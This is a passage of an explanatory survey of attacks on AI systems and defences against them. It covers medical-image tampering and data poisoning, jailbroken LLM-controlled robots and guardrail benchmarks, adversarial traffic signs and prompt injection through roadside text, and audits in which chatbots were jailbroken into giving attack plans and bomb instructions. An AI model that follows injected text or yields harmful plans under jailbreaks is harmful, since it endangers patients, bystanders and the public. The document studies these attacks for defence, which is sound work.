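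Random changes of the same maximum size did no harm, so the model wasn't simply sensitive to noise. The tokenizer trained on medical images was the most accurate of the four that the team compared, but also the most vulnerable to the attack. When a classifier worked directly from its codes, the attack cut the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.24, compared with a drop from 0.91 to 0.72 for a general-purpose tokenizer with the same architecture. The two were also trained differently in other ways, so medical data may not be the cause. The test on LLaVA-Med used a small set of images and a stronger alteration than the tokenizer comparison did.

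This study matters in practice because the attack needed little access. Finlayson's team had to know or guess the classifier's design. A company that builds its product on a public tokenizer has already given attackers that information, even if it keeps everything else secret. The attacker must still get the altered image into the system.

### False medical information in training data

Data poisoning requires no access to a hospital, because the attacker tampers with the text a model learns from. Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001 percent of its tokens (words and word fragments) with medical misinformation was enough to make the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors.

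The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, another case where errors on chosen topics didn't show up in an average score. A hospital comparing models by these scores would have had no reason to avoid a poisoned one. The team proposed checking a model's answers against a structured database of medical knowledge. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news report on the work, this could catch about 90% of the harmful content.

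These were text models, so the result applies only indirectly to image reading, though vision-language models also learn much of what a finding means from text. The team also poisoned models it had trained for the experiment. Commercial developers combine and filter many sources, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the same share of false text would remain in the training data.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes errors made by medical language models that researchers had manipulated through their instructions or through additional training. Some recommended ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys further, to patients with kidney disease. Some suggested MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers, although the scanner's magnet can interfere with the device. A pharmacist or a radiographer would probably recognise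 these mistakes, but a patient asking at home might not. The models also gave plausible reasons for wrong conclusions.

### Defences

#### Signatures and tamper detection

The most direct defence against tampering is for the scanner to sign each image. It computes the signature from the image and a secret key, so if anyone changes the image without the key, the signature no longer matches. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already has a place for signatures. Some suppliers of hospital image storage offered the feature in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use it. The same year, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a similar defence, in which the hospital would store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured and compare it later.

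Neither team measured how well signing images would work in a hospital. In principle, it should catch nearly all changes made after the scan, as long as the keys stay secret and the viewing software checks the signatures. It can't catch problems that arise before the scan, so a scanner would still sign the image of a slide that had a misleading pen mark on it. Signing also doesn't protect against poisoned training data.

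Tamper detection means recognising a fake from the image itself, which would be useful for older scans without signatures, but the measured results are discouraging. Mirsky and colleagues found that a published method for detecting disturbances in a camera's noise pattern didn't work on their altered CT scans without modification, because CT images have a different kind of noise. Radiologists who had been warned about tampering did little better. Their accuracy was 61 percent for added tumours and 39 percent for removed ones, and they also flagged many genuine findings as fakes. A hospital that acted on those suspicions would delay treatment for people who had cancer.

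#### Robust training and filters

In adversarial training, developers include altered images with the correct labels in the training data, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. Pal and colleagues found that this helped somewhat. Their attack had reduced one classifier's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.44, and adversarial training raised it to 0.54, only slightly better than guessing. Blurring or compressing the images raised it only to 0.46.

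*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) reports a smaller test on 150 chest X-rays, in which an attack lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89.3 to 62.0 percent. Taking a majority vote over several shifted and flipped copies of each image raised it to 72.7 percent. Blurring lowered it to 34.7 percent, about what guessing among the three possible answers would achieve, so the blur had probably destroyed the detail the classifier needed.

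The two authors point out that their alterations were no larger than the changes that scanner calibration and image compression produce every day, and conclude that clinical AI may already be failing in routine use. This doesn't follow, because Finlayson and colleagues stress that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident, and Loughzali and colleagues found random changes of the same maximum size harmless. Ordinary image quality problems can cause errors, but an attack is a poor way to estimate how many errors they cause.

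Defences also tend to fail once an attacker knows about them. Loughzali and colleagues tested six, including added noise and several kinds of retraining. None repaired every failure, and several stopped working when the researchers designed the attack with the defence in mind. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier whether its testers knew about the defence when they attacked it. Defences may also reduce accuracy on images that nobody has tampered with, which would mean more mistakes for the great majority of patients. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2019 that the general-purpose defences of the time made models noticeably less accurate.

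#### Instructions to the model

A simple defence for vision-language models is to tell the model what to disregard. Clusmann and colleagues instructed their four models to answer ethically. This reduced the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 percent, but the other three models showed no significant improvement. Adding another copy of the same model as a supervisor, told to look for malicious content, didn't help those three either. In the pen-mark study, an instruction to consider only the tissue did not significantly change accuracy when labels were misleading.

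Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. Under attack, this prompt raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42 to 67 percent but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50 to 37 percent. The false caption had already affected the intermediate steps, which seem to have led GPT-o4-mini-high to the attacker's answer. A hospital can't assume that an instruction that protects one model will protect its next version.

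#### A second reader

Most of these researchers recommend keeping a clinician involved. How much that helps depends on whether the clinician can fail for the same reason as the software. The images that Pal and colleagues made for a single disease almost never changed a clinician's reading, so an independent look would catch nearly all of the software's errors. The fake tumours in the scans that Mirsky and colleagues made fooled both the software and all three radiologists, so another radiologist's opinion would have added false reassurance. A different kind of check, such as a repeat scan on another machine or a comparison with the patient's earlier scans, would be more useful there.

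The clinician also has to look at the image before accepting the software's answer. Let $m$ be the share of cancers that the software misses, $a$ the share of its all-clear reports that a doctor accepts without examining the image, and $r$ the share of cancers the doctor misses when reading alone. If the doctor follows up every cancer that the software reports, and their own mistakes are independent of the software's, the share of cancers that both miss is

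$$M = m\,[a + (1-a)\,r]$$

GPT-4o missed 22 percent of cancers without an attack and 89 percent with one. Suppose the doctor would miss 5 percent on their own.

| Share of all-clear reports the doctor accepts without looking | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 21.4% |
| 100% | 22% | 89% |

The same attack therefore leads to about 3 extra missed cancers per 100 patients if the doctor is careful, and 67 if the doctor never looks. None of the experiments measured $a$, because they tested either the software alone or clinicians who did not see the software's opinion. For the kind of tampering that Mirsky and colleagues studied, $r$ rises to about 90 percent, so a careful doctor makes little difference.

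### From the laboratory to a patient

All the image attacks require someone to change what the software receives. Only Mirsky and colleagues tested this step in a real hospital. In a covert penetration test (a staged break-in to find weaknesses), they connected a device to the hospital's network and intercepted and altered CT scans, which the network didn't encrypt. The supplier of the hospital's image storage system, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that its client hospitals didn't turn encryption on because it was "not common practice". This suggests that the hospital wasn't unusual in 2019, but a test of one hospital then doesn't show whether all hospitals have the same weakness now.

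An attacker with access to the network can also make money more simply by locking the hospital's records and demanding a ransom, as criminals already do. This requires no knowledge of tumours. Mirsky and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker alters a few scans and then charges the hospital to learn which ones. That could hurt patients the attacker never chose, because doctors would have to distrust every recent scan until they had repeated it. An insider, such as a dermatologist who commits billing fraud, already has legitimate access to the photographs, so encryption and passwords wouldn't stop them. The only obstacle might be a digital signature made inside the camera.

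The software in these experiments also differs from what hospitals buy. Finlayson, Pal, and Gabriel and Yusuf attacked classifiers that their own teams had trained. Mirsky's screening program came from a competition, and the vision-language models were general products or research models. When Clusmann and colleagues wrote their pen-mark study in late 2024, no vision-language model was licensed as a medical device. A licensed product might share a design with one of the tested systems and be just as vulnerable, or its maker might have added checks that the researchers' versions lacked. Regulators can require tests like these before approving a product, but a general chatbot will describe a scan for anyone who uploads one, whether or not the chatbot is licensed. The person reading the answer may be the patient, with no radiologist involved.

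## Experiments on robots and vehicles

A robot may act on a language model's output within seconds, often before anyone has read it, whereas a radiologist can recheck a scan before anyone treats the patient. Researchers have therefore tested whether attacks that work on chatbots and image classifiers also work on robots and vehicles, and whether a second program can stop a dangerous plan in time.

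### From a spoken request to a movement

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot controlled by a language model carries out a request. The model receives the request as text, along with a description of the surroundings, and writes a plan, an ordered list of actions. Other software translates each action into commands for the robot's hardware. The motors move, the sensors record the outcome, and the model uses this information to plan the next step.

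If someone asks for a cup from the kitchen, the plan might be to go to the kitchen, pick up the cup, come back and put it down. The model usually chooses these actions from a list of skills engineers have already built. Conventional control software then works out the path and the speed of each wheel.

Some newer robots have no separate planner. In a vision-language-action model, a single neural network turns images and words directly into motor commands. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the model as a probability distribution:

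$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid v_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, l)$$

This is the probability of each possible action $a_t$ at time $t$, given the camera images $v$ and joint positions $s$ up to that time and the request $l$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the numbers that developers adjust in training, mostly by having the model imitate recorded demonstrations. Some of these models divide a continuous quantity, such as the speed of a gripper, into numbered steps and generate the step numbers the way a chatbot generates words. Such a model may produce no written plan that anyone could check before the robot moves. Training is also vulnerable to data poisoning, because developers often combine demonstrations from many sources. One popular collection holds about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions.

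A language model that controls a robot may refuse a harmful request in words and still issue the commands that carry it out. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's language and its actions. The model can produce both a reply for the user and a list of commands for the robot, and the robot's software acts only on the list. Developers have trained language models mainly to avoid harmful text, and a list such as "go to the shelf, push" contains nothing offensive. A tester who read only the replies would wrongly conclude that the robot was safe.

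Robots are harder to jailbreak than chatbots in one way. A chatbot jailbreak succeeds once the model produces the forbidden text, but a robot can only execute commands that its software supports and its body can perform. According to Huang and colleagues, many jailbreaks designed for chatbots fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or invented commands. Ordinary requests can fail too. A robot may behave differently when a user says "grab" instead of "pick up", even though a chatbot would treat them the same way.

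Filters that look for harmful words are also less useful, because a command such as "move forward" is safe in an empty room but not at the top of a staircase.

### Harmful commands on real robots

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled commercial robot, with a planner that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers tried seven kinds of harmful request, each worded five ways, including running into a nearby person, knocking a shelf onto someone, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching a person. The planner refused all 35 requests when the researchers asked directly, and complied with all 35 when they used an automated jailbreak.

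Earlier work by the same five researchers had produced similar behaviour, including collisions with people and blocked emergency exits, even on commercial robots. In the Jackal experiment, the robot was a commercial product but the planner was a research system, so the result doesn't show that a customer could make a Jackal as delivered do these things. The researchers also counted compliance with requests, not injuries, and a small robot that drives into an adult may do little damage.

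A jailbreak requires access to the channel the robot takes instructions from, but Huang and colleagues describe other attacks in their survey that don't. Researchers have built backdoors that activate when the robot's camera detects a particular object, although poor lighting or an awkward camera angle can prevent this. If the language model runs in a distant data centre, an intruder on the network can change its commands on the way to the robot. In one of the survey's examples, the model orders a cleaning robot to stop, but the robot receives an order to continue. Better refusal training would not prevent this, because the model made the right decision.

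### How a guardrail checks a plan

A guardrail is a separate program that inspects a robot's instructions, plans or movements and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. Ravichandran and colleagues built one called RoboGuard and gave it general rules in ordinary language, such as not to harm anyone, to respect privacy and to avoid hazardous areas. These rules are too vague for a computer to enforce, so a language model first applies them to the robot's current map. This model never receives the user's request, so it is much harder to influence with a jailbreak.

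Suppose the map shows a person standing in the corridor, and the user has tricked the planner into driving the robot into them. From the rule against harm, the model might write $G\,\neg\,\text{goto(corridor)}$. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, $G$ means "at all times" and $\neg$ means "not", so the robot must never go to the corridor. RoboGuard joins all such rules into one condition:

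$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so a plan must satisfy every rule. An ordinary algorithm then checks the plan one action at a time. Going to the kitchen breaks no rule, but going to the corridor does. If the plan breaks no rule, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies the rules and keeps as much of the original as possible.

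The check continues as the robot moves. In one test, the researchers told the Jackal to find a person and hit them. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first, since there was nobody on the map. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a new rule and stopped it from approaching.

| Attack success rate | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
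| Simulation, fixed jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Simulation, automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, automated jailbreak by an attacker who can see RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |
| Real Jackal, automated jailbreak | 100% | 0% |

Each simulated rate comes from 210 trials. RoboGuard also allowed every harmless task, but only ten were tested, and they involved finding objects and inspecting safe areas. A rule keeping the robot out of the corridor wouldn't interfere with most such tasks, but it would stop the robot from bringing a drink to the person there.

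Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's final plan always satisfies the rules its language model has written, but not that those rules are right. Some of the failures in simulation happened because the model did not recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, found a worse error. A user's request would have left an oven running with its door open, and RoboGuard's model wrote a rule that forbade the robot to switch the oven off, which the algorithm then enforced.

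The quality of the rules depended heavily on whether the model reasoned before writing them. In one set of simulated tests, attacks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time when the model reasoned step by step first, and 12.8 percent of the time when it wrote the rule immediately.

### Six guardrails under the same attacks

Developers usually test a guardrail on tasks they have chosen themselves. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared six guardrails under the same conditions. The tests used a household simulator, five jailbreak methods, 300 harmful instructions (involving fires, electric shocks and poisoning, for example) and 300 harmless ones. The language model used as the planner was either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2.

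The guardrails work in different ways. Llama Guard and EMBGuard are classifiers trained to label text or images as safe or unsafe. MADRA has several language models debate whether an instruction is dangerous. RoboGuard checks the finished plan. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each action just before the robot performs it. AgentSpec uses fixed rules, while RoboSafe uses rules written by a language model.

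| | Attacks in which it intervened (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) | Attacks that ended in simulated harm (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) | Harmless tasks blocked (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | – | 48% / 42% | – |
| Llama Guard | 60% / 60% | 20% / 18% | 3% |
| EMBGuard | 67% / 68% | 20% / 17% | 18% |
| MADRA | 78% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 6% |
| RoboGuard | 18% / 7% | 24% / 24% | 3% |
| AgentSpec | 20% / 20% | 36% / 32% | 4% |
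| RoboSafe | 93% / 77% | 6% / 15% | 75% |

The figures for Llama Guard and EMBGuard are for the versions that read only the user's text, before any planning. Every guardrail reduced harm, and RoboSafe reduced it most. But with GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe also blocked 91 percent of harmless tasks and intervened in almost the same share of attacks, so it hardly distinguished dangerous instructions from safe ones. A robot with RoboSafe completed 11 percent of its harmless tasks, compared with 65 percent for a robot with no guardrail, and most owners would turn RoboSafe off as a result.

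Llama Guard separated the two kinds of instruction much better and ranked first overall. The ranking averages five measures of protection, usefulness and speed, and gives delay the same weight as simulated harm. With Llama Guard in place, about one attack in five still ended in harm.

With GPT-4o, RoboGuard intervened in 18 percent of attacks, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points, more than the interventions could explain even if every one had prevented harm. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to prompt the planner for a safer plan, so the benchmark may not have counted some of the resulting changes as interventions.

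RoboGuard also did much worse in the benchmark than in its designers' own tests. Under the same automated jailbreak, 29 percent of attacks ended in harm, compared with 2.3 percent in the designers' simulation. The two studies measured success differently, and the designers' robot mainly travelled and inspected things, while the benchmark's robot also handled household objects and appliances. The difference is a good reason to distrust any guardrail's score until someone else has tested the guardrail on other tasks.

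Two guardrails missed more attacks when Wang and colleagues gave them the robot's camera image along with the text. Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 40 to 54 percent, and EMBGuard's rose from 33 to 64 percent. They suggest that a picture of an ordinary room makes a dangerous instruction look harmless. Adding the image also reduced false alarms.

Checking also takes time. The two classifiers needed less than a second per task and AgentSpec almost none, but RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds, MADRA 9.7 and RoboSafe 22.8. A household robot can wait that long before it starts to tidy a room, but if a child runs in front of it, a separate, faster system would have to prevent the collision. A guardrail that checks each action may also intervene only after the robot has completed part of a harmful plan.

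Even without a guardrail, fewer than half of the attacks ended in simulated harm. One likely reason is that the robot wasn't very capable, since it also failed at about a third of its harmless tasks. A better planner would presumably complete more harmful tasks, unless it refused more often. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not apply to robots with newer models.

#### Requests with a safe part and a dangerous part

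Most guardrails accept or reject a request as a whole. Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which hid one dangerous step among legitimate ones. A correct response carried out every legitimate step and left out the dangerous one. The few instructions with no legitimate part required a full refusal.

| | Dangerous step in the final plan | Whole request handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
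| No guardrail | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 9% | 16% |
| SafePlan | 5% | 20% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 84% |

SafePlan, an earlier guardrail, screens the request before checking the plan. In the oven example, it detected the fire hazard and rejected the whole request, including the harmless instruction to put an oven mitt on the counter. Taheri and colleagues designed RuleGraph, which divides the request into parts and discards the dangerous ones. It then makes a plan for each relevant safety rule and merges these plans step by step, checking each merged plan again. It also completed all 40 instructions in a separate set that contained only safe ones.

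RuleGraph's designers produced these results using instructions they wrote themselves, and the case of RoboGuard suggests that RuleGraph could score lower in other tests. Zero successes in 97 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent.

#### Simulated and physical tests

Wang and colleagues tested only in a simulator. Taheri and colleagues checked plans in a simpler simulator that tracks where objects are and whether an action is possible, but not how anything moves. Among these guardrail studies, only Ravichandran and colleagues used a physical robot, and RoboGuard did better on the robot than in simulation. The researchers attribute this to the harder situations they could create in the simulator. The physical test was also small. None of the 35 attacks succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8 percent.

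Simulation can also make a guardrail look better by supplying a correct list of objects and their positions. A real robot has to build its map from imperfect sensors. If the robot mistakes a person for a coat stand, RoboGuard won't write a rule to protect that person. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail needs an accurate map and that a badly corrupted one would cause failures. Huang and colleagues also warn that success in a controlled simulation doesn't capture the uncertainty of long tasks in real surroundings.

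### Altered signs and cars on sale

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues carried out the best-known attack on a vehicle's perception by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. To a person, the stickers looked like vandalism. The experiment showed that an adversarial example could survive changes in distance and angle, which many people had doubted. But the team tested a research classifier that didn't control the car.

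A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign-recognition system of a commercial car in real driving conditions. This answered the objection that such attacks worked only on research software. But a test of one car can't show how common the weakness is, especially since researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures.

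*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, gives a much better estimate of how often these attacks work on commercial cars. The researchers tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four car models on sale. Across 30 test combinations, the attacks had a success rate of 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent reported in the original papers.

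The main explanation the researchers propose is that commercial systems remember signs. Once the software has recognised a stop sign at a certain place, it keeps that result until the car has passed, even if the sign disappears from view. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore fool the software throughout the approach. Let $p$ be the chance that an altered sign stays hidden in one video frame, and $q$ the chance that a fake sign deceives the software in one frame. If the $n$ frames were independent, the chances of success over the whole approach would be

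$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If an attack has an independent 85 percent chance of hiding a sign in each frame and must hide it in all 20 frames, it would succeed only 4 percent of the time. A laboratory test that counted individual frames would give the same attack a success rate of 85 percent.

Memory makes real signs harder to hide, but it also helps fake signs succeed. A fake that deceives the software in only 15 percent of frames would have a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 frames, and the software would then remember it. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other, so the real figures would be less extreme. A manufacturer can require several detections before the system accepts a sign, which would make fakes harder to pass off but real signs easier to hide.

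Some of the published attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, so the low average doesn't mean that every car is safe.

A successful attack on sign recognition does not necessarily cause a crash. In many cars, the recognised sign only appears on the dashboard or adjusts a speed setting, and a driver is still watching the road. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* points out that a self-driving car that misses a hidden stop sign can still detect crossing traffic and brake. The car could still crash if the crossing vehicle appeared too late for it to stop.

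### Driving systems that read text

A vision-language model can read a roadside poster, which makes it open to prompt injection. Conventional sign-recognition software can't follow a sentence on a poster because it only sorts signs into a fixed set of categories. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes experiments with misleading signs in three applications. The attack success rate reached 81.8 percent for driving, 68.1 percent for drones making an emergency landing and 95.5 percent for drones tracking an object. The team tested GPT-4o and InternVL, a model that can run on a vehicle's own computer.

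The driving tests used photographs of real roads, and the drone tests used simulators. The researchers also put printed signs in the corridors of a university building, and the signs overrode the navigation of a small robotic car under different lighting. This shows that the attack can work through a real camera on a moving machine. The researchers did not test a commercial car and had not yet studied heavy rain or other bad weather.

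The Drive considers these attacks more alarming than altered stop signs because text could make a driving system ignore its other safety measures. In one case, a sign led the model to choose to drive through a crossing with pedestrians on it. But the model was choosing an action for a photograph, so there was no separate braking system to override. The sign might have no effect on an emergency brake that works independently of the language model. The Drive's concern is justified if the same model also decides when to brake.

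A self-driving car can't ignore all text, because it has to obey road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three signs that all tell a car to turn right. One directs it around a roadblock, one points to a car park unrelated to its journey, and one would send it off a cliff. Because the words are identical, the correct response depends on the surroundings and the purpose of the trip.

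The researchers tested seven vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on household robot tasks and image editing. Many models could read the text but seldom used it, in some cases in fewer than 10 percent of decisions. This protected them from misleading signs, but they also ignored useful warnings, such as a notice that a microwave was out of order. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model ignores signs, which would be dangerous on a road. By contrast, models with a better understanding of space were more likely to follow misleading text than helpful text.

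Six existing defences made the models ignore too many helpful signs. Chang and colleagues proposed a defence that separates the component that describes the scene from the one that chooses the action, and checks whether each sign is relevant and reliable. With this defence, the models followed more than 95 percent of helpful signs and only about 3 percent of misleading ones. They report that the attacks and the defence also worked on a physical system. They counted an attack as successful when the plan moved closer to the sign's instruction than to the user's, so a successful attack was not necessarily dangerous.

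### From research models to products

The success rate of published traffic-sign attacks fell to about an eighth, from 51.6 to 6.67 percent, when they were tested on cars on sale. Nobody has made the same comparison for robots by trying one set of published attacks on many commercial models. The Jackal jailbreak worked on all 35 attempts, but the researchers had supplied the robot's planner, so they had not tested a finished product with its manufacturer's own protections.

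There is still reason to expect that more laboratory attacks will work outside the laboratory on robots than on conventional sign-recognition systems. A carmaker's software is usually proprietary, so an attacker who develops a sticker on a research classifier can't be sure it will work on the carmaker's design. A robot company may rent the same general-purpose language model that researchers use, such as GPT-4o, which Ravichandran and colleagues used. A jailbreak that works on the model could then work on the robot with few changes. The resulting harm would depend on the manufacturer's guardrails, the robot's limited skills and its physical strength.

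Driving systems that read text fall somewhere in between. They may also use widely available models, but a commercial car can combine several sensors and remember what it has already detected. Dividing the 81.8 percent success rate on photographs by eight wouldn't reliably estimate the risk on a road, because sign memory may work differently for a sentence than for a stop sign. Memory might even help the attacker, as it does with fake signs, if the car keeps following an instruction after the poster is out of sight.

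## Tests of whether chatbots help plan attacks

Researchers can try an attack on a real robot, but they can't let anyone carry out a violent plan to see whether a chatbot's advice works, so they ask the chatbot for help and judge the answer. Such tests can show whether a company's safeguards work, but they show much less about whether the answer would make an attack more likely or more deadly.

### Four chatbots and two scenarios

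In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, covertly tested the four most used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes the results. GAO chose two scenarios after discussions with experts. In one, AI helps someone build an improvised explosive device that would cause mass casualties. In the other, it helps someone attack the electrical grid to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled the four A to D, so that readers can't tell which company's product did what.

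All four chatbots produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and execute an attack, each in less than 12 hours. All four suggested specific locations, and three suggested when to act. Every chatbot's safeguards were triggered at some point, but the investigators got past them every time with common techniques.

GAO's table of results puts refusals, removed answers and suspended accounts in a single row, so it doesn't show which companies did more than refuse. The difference would matter with a real attacker, who could try again after a refusal, whereas a suspension may alert staff to the conversation, and they can call the police.

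To check the plans, GAO first worked out with experts which parts it could safely validate, then used research, surveillance and interviews. One of the experts commanded the bomb squad of a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology and cybersecurity audits, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

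The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that investigators who visited the sites found that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that an obstruction would have hindered another. GAO still considered all four plans viable. A real attacker could also have found these mistakes by visiting the sites, but other people might have noticed the attacker there.

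A bomb technician can judge whether a device would work if built correctly, but can less easily judge whether an untrained person would build it correctly, because the technician fills in missing steps from experience. FedScoop quotes GAO's conclusion that its investigators could have caused "grave harm" if they had been malicious and had carried out the plans. The tests are good evidence that the investigators had usable plans. But nobody tried to obtain materials, build anything or avoid arrest, so the tests provide little evidence about what would have happened if someone had tried to carry out the plans.

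GAO also tested each chatbot only once, as ABC News notes. The report describes its sample as not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage. A single success is enough to prove that people can get past these safeguards, but one test per chatbot can't show which company has the best ones. A chatbot might have done badly because its safeguards were weak, its scenario was easier, or the investigator found a good approach early by chance. Random assignment stopped GAO from deliberately giving a particular company the easier scenario, but with two chatbots in each scenario it couldn't even out the other differences.

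### The companies' replies

Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that persistent testers can obtain harmful material if they lie about why they want it. Mascaro reports that the company took GAO's finding seriously but said it couldn't verify it. Google replied that the tests had used earlier models and that it was still improving its models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to make each release safer. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests.

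According to FedScoop, Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models and said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. The covert test was a fair test of the layers that act during a conversation, because the investigators used the same product as the public, and in all four cases those layers weren't enough. It was a much weaker test of any layer that acts afterwards, such as reviewing suspicious accounts and reporting them to the police.

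Google's point about earlier models would apply to almost any published test. GAO tested in the spring and published in November, and by then the companies had released new versions. Google's reply would be more persuasive with evidence that the new versions resist the same approach.

### Instructions that a specialist followed

For an investigation published in December 2026, the BBC used publicly available techniques in April to get past chatbots' safeguards. Versions of Grok and Gemini gave it detailed instructions for an explosive device. *Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the BBC had licensed explosives experts assess whether the instructions worked. *BBC Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) adds that a licensed specialist followed the instructions, built the device and detonated it at a controlled site.

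Four months later, the BBC tried the same techniques, and most of the models refused. But in October, researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI used similar public techniques and again got detailed information from many models, including versions of Grok and Gemini. The companies' claim that their products had improved therefore seems to have been true but incomplete, since the fixes stopped the techniques the BBC had used in April but did much less against similar ones. Defences for medical images had a similar weakness, and several stopped working once researchers designed attacks with those defences in mind.

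A detonation is better evidence that a set of instructions describes a working device than an expert's opinion is. But a licensed specialist can buy materials legally, knows how to handle them and may correct a mistake without thinking about it. A beginner might need a chatbot's help in a way the specialist doesn't, but nobody can responsibly ask a beginner to build a bomb. The BBC's result therefore rules out the reassuring possibility that the answers only looked convincing, but it doesn't show how far they would have taken an untrained person.

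### Accounts posing as 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, worked with CNN on a larger test of ten chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The supposed boys signalled an interest in violence. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the researchers based the scenarios on kinds of attack that have happened in the United States and the European Union, including school shootings and knife attacks.

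Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. The news summary *Study: 8 of 10 AI Chatbots Helped Teens Plan Violent Attacks* gives figures for all 720 responses:

| Type of response | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Help that the user could act on | 75.8% | 546 |
| Direct refusal | 18.9% | 136 |
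| Neither | 5.3% | 38 |

The chatbots differed widely in how often they helped. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time. If each chatbot gave 72 responses, and My AI and Claude helped in fewer than half of theirs, the other eight together must have helped in at least 82 percent of theirs. Parents and schools would learn more from the figure for the chatbot their children use than from the overall 75.8 percent.

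Unlike GAO, CCDH and CNN had their testers show an interest in violence, which gave chatbots good reason to refuse even ordinary requests. In one example, a chatbot provided a map of a school campus to a tester posing as a boy who had hinted at a shooting. Such a map is harmless in almost every conversation, but providing it after that hint was a serious safeguard failure. Even so, it may have added nothing to what the boy could find out for himself, since the map was probably on the school's website.

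For the same reason, the 75.8 percent figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give dangerous technical information. A campus map and instructions for a weapon could both count as help that a user can act on, although the instructions would presumably be much harder to find elsewhere.

### Why the scores differ

Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, ran a benchmark on 27 models and reported that about a third gave useful help. That is far below CCDH's eight in ten and GAO's four in four. Some of the gap arises because the three groups tested different models, but their results would probably differ even if they had tested the same ones.

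#### Who judges, and what counts

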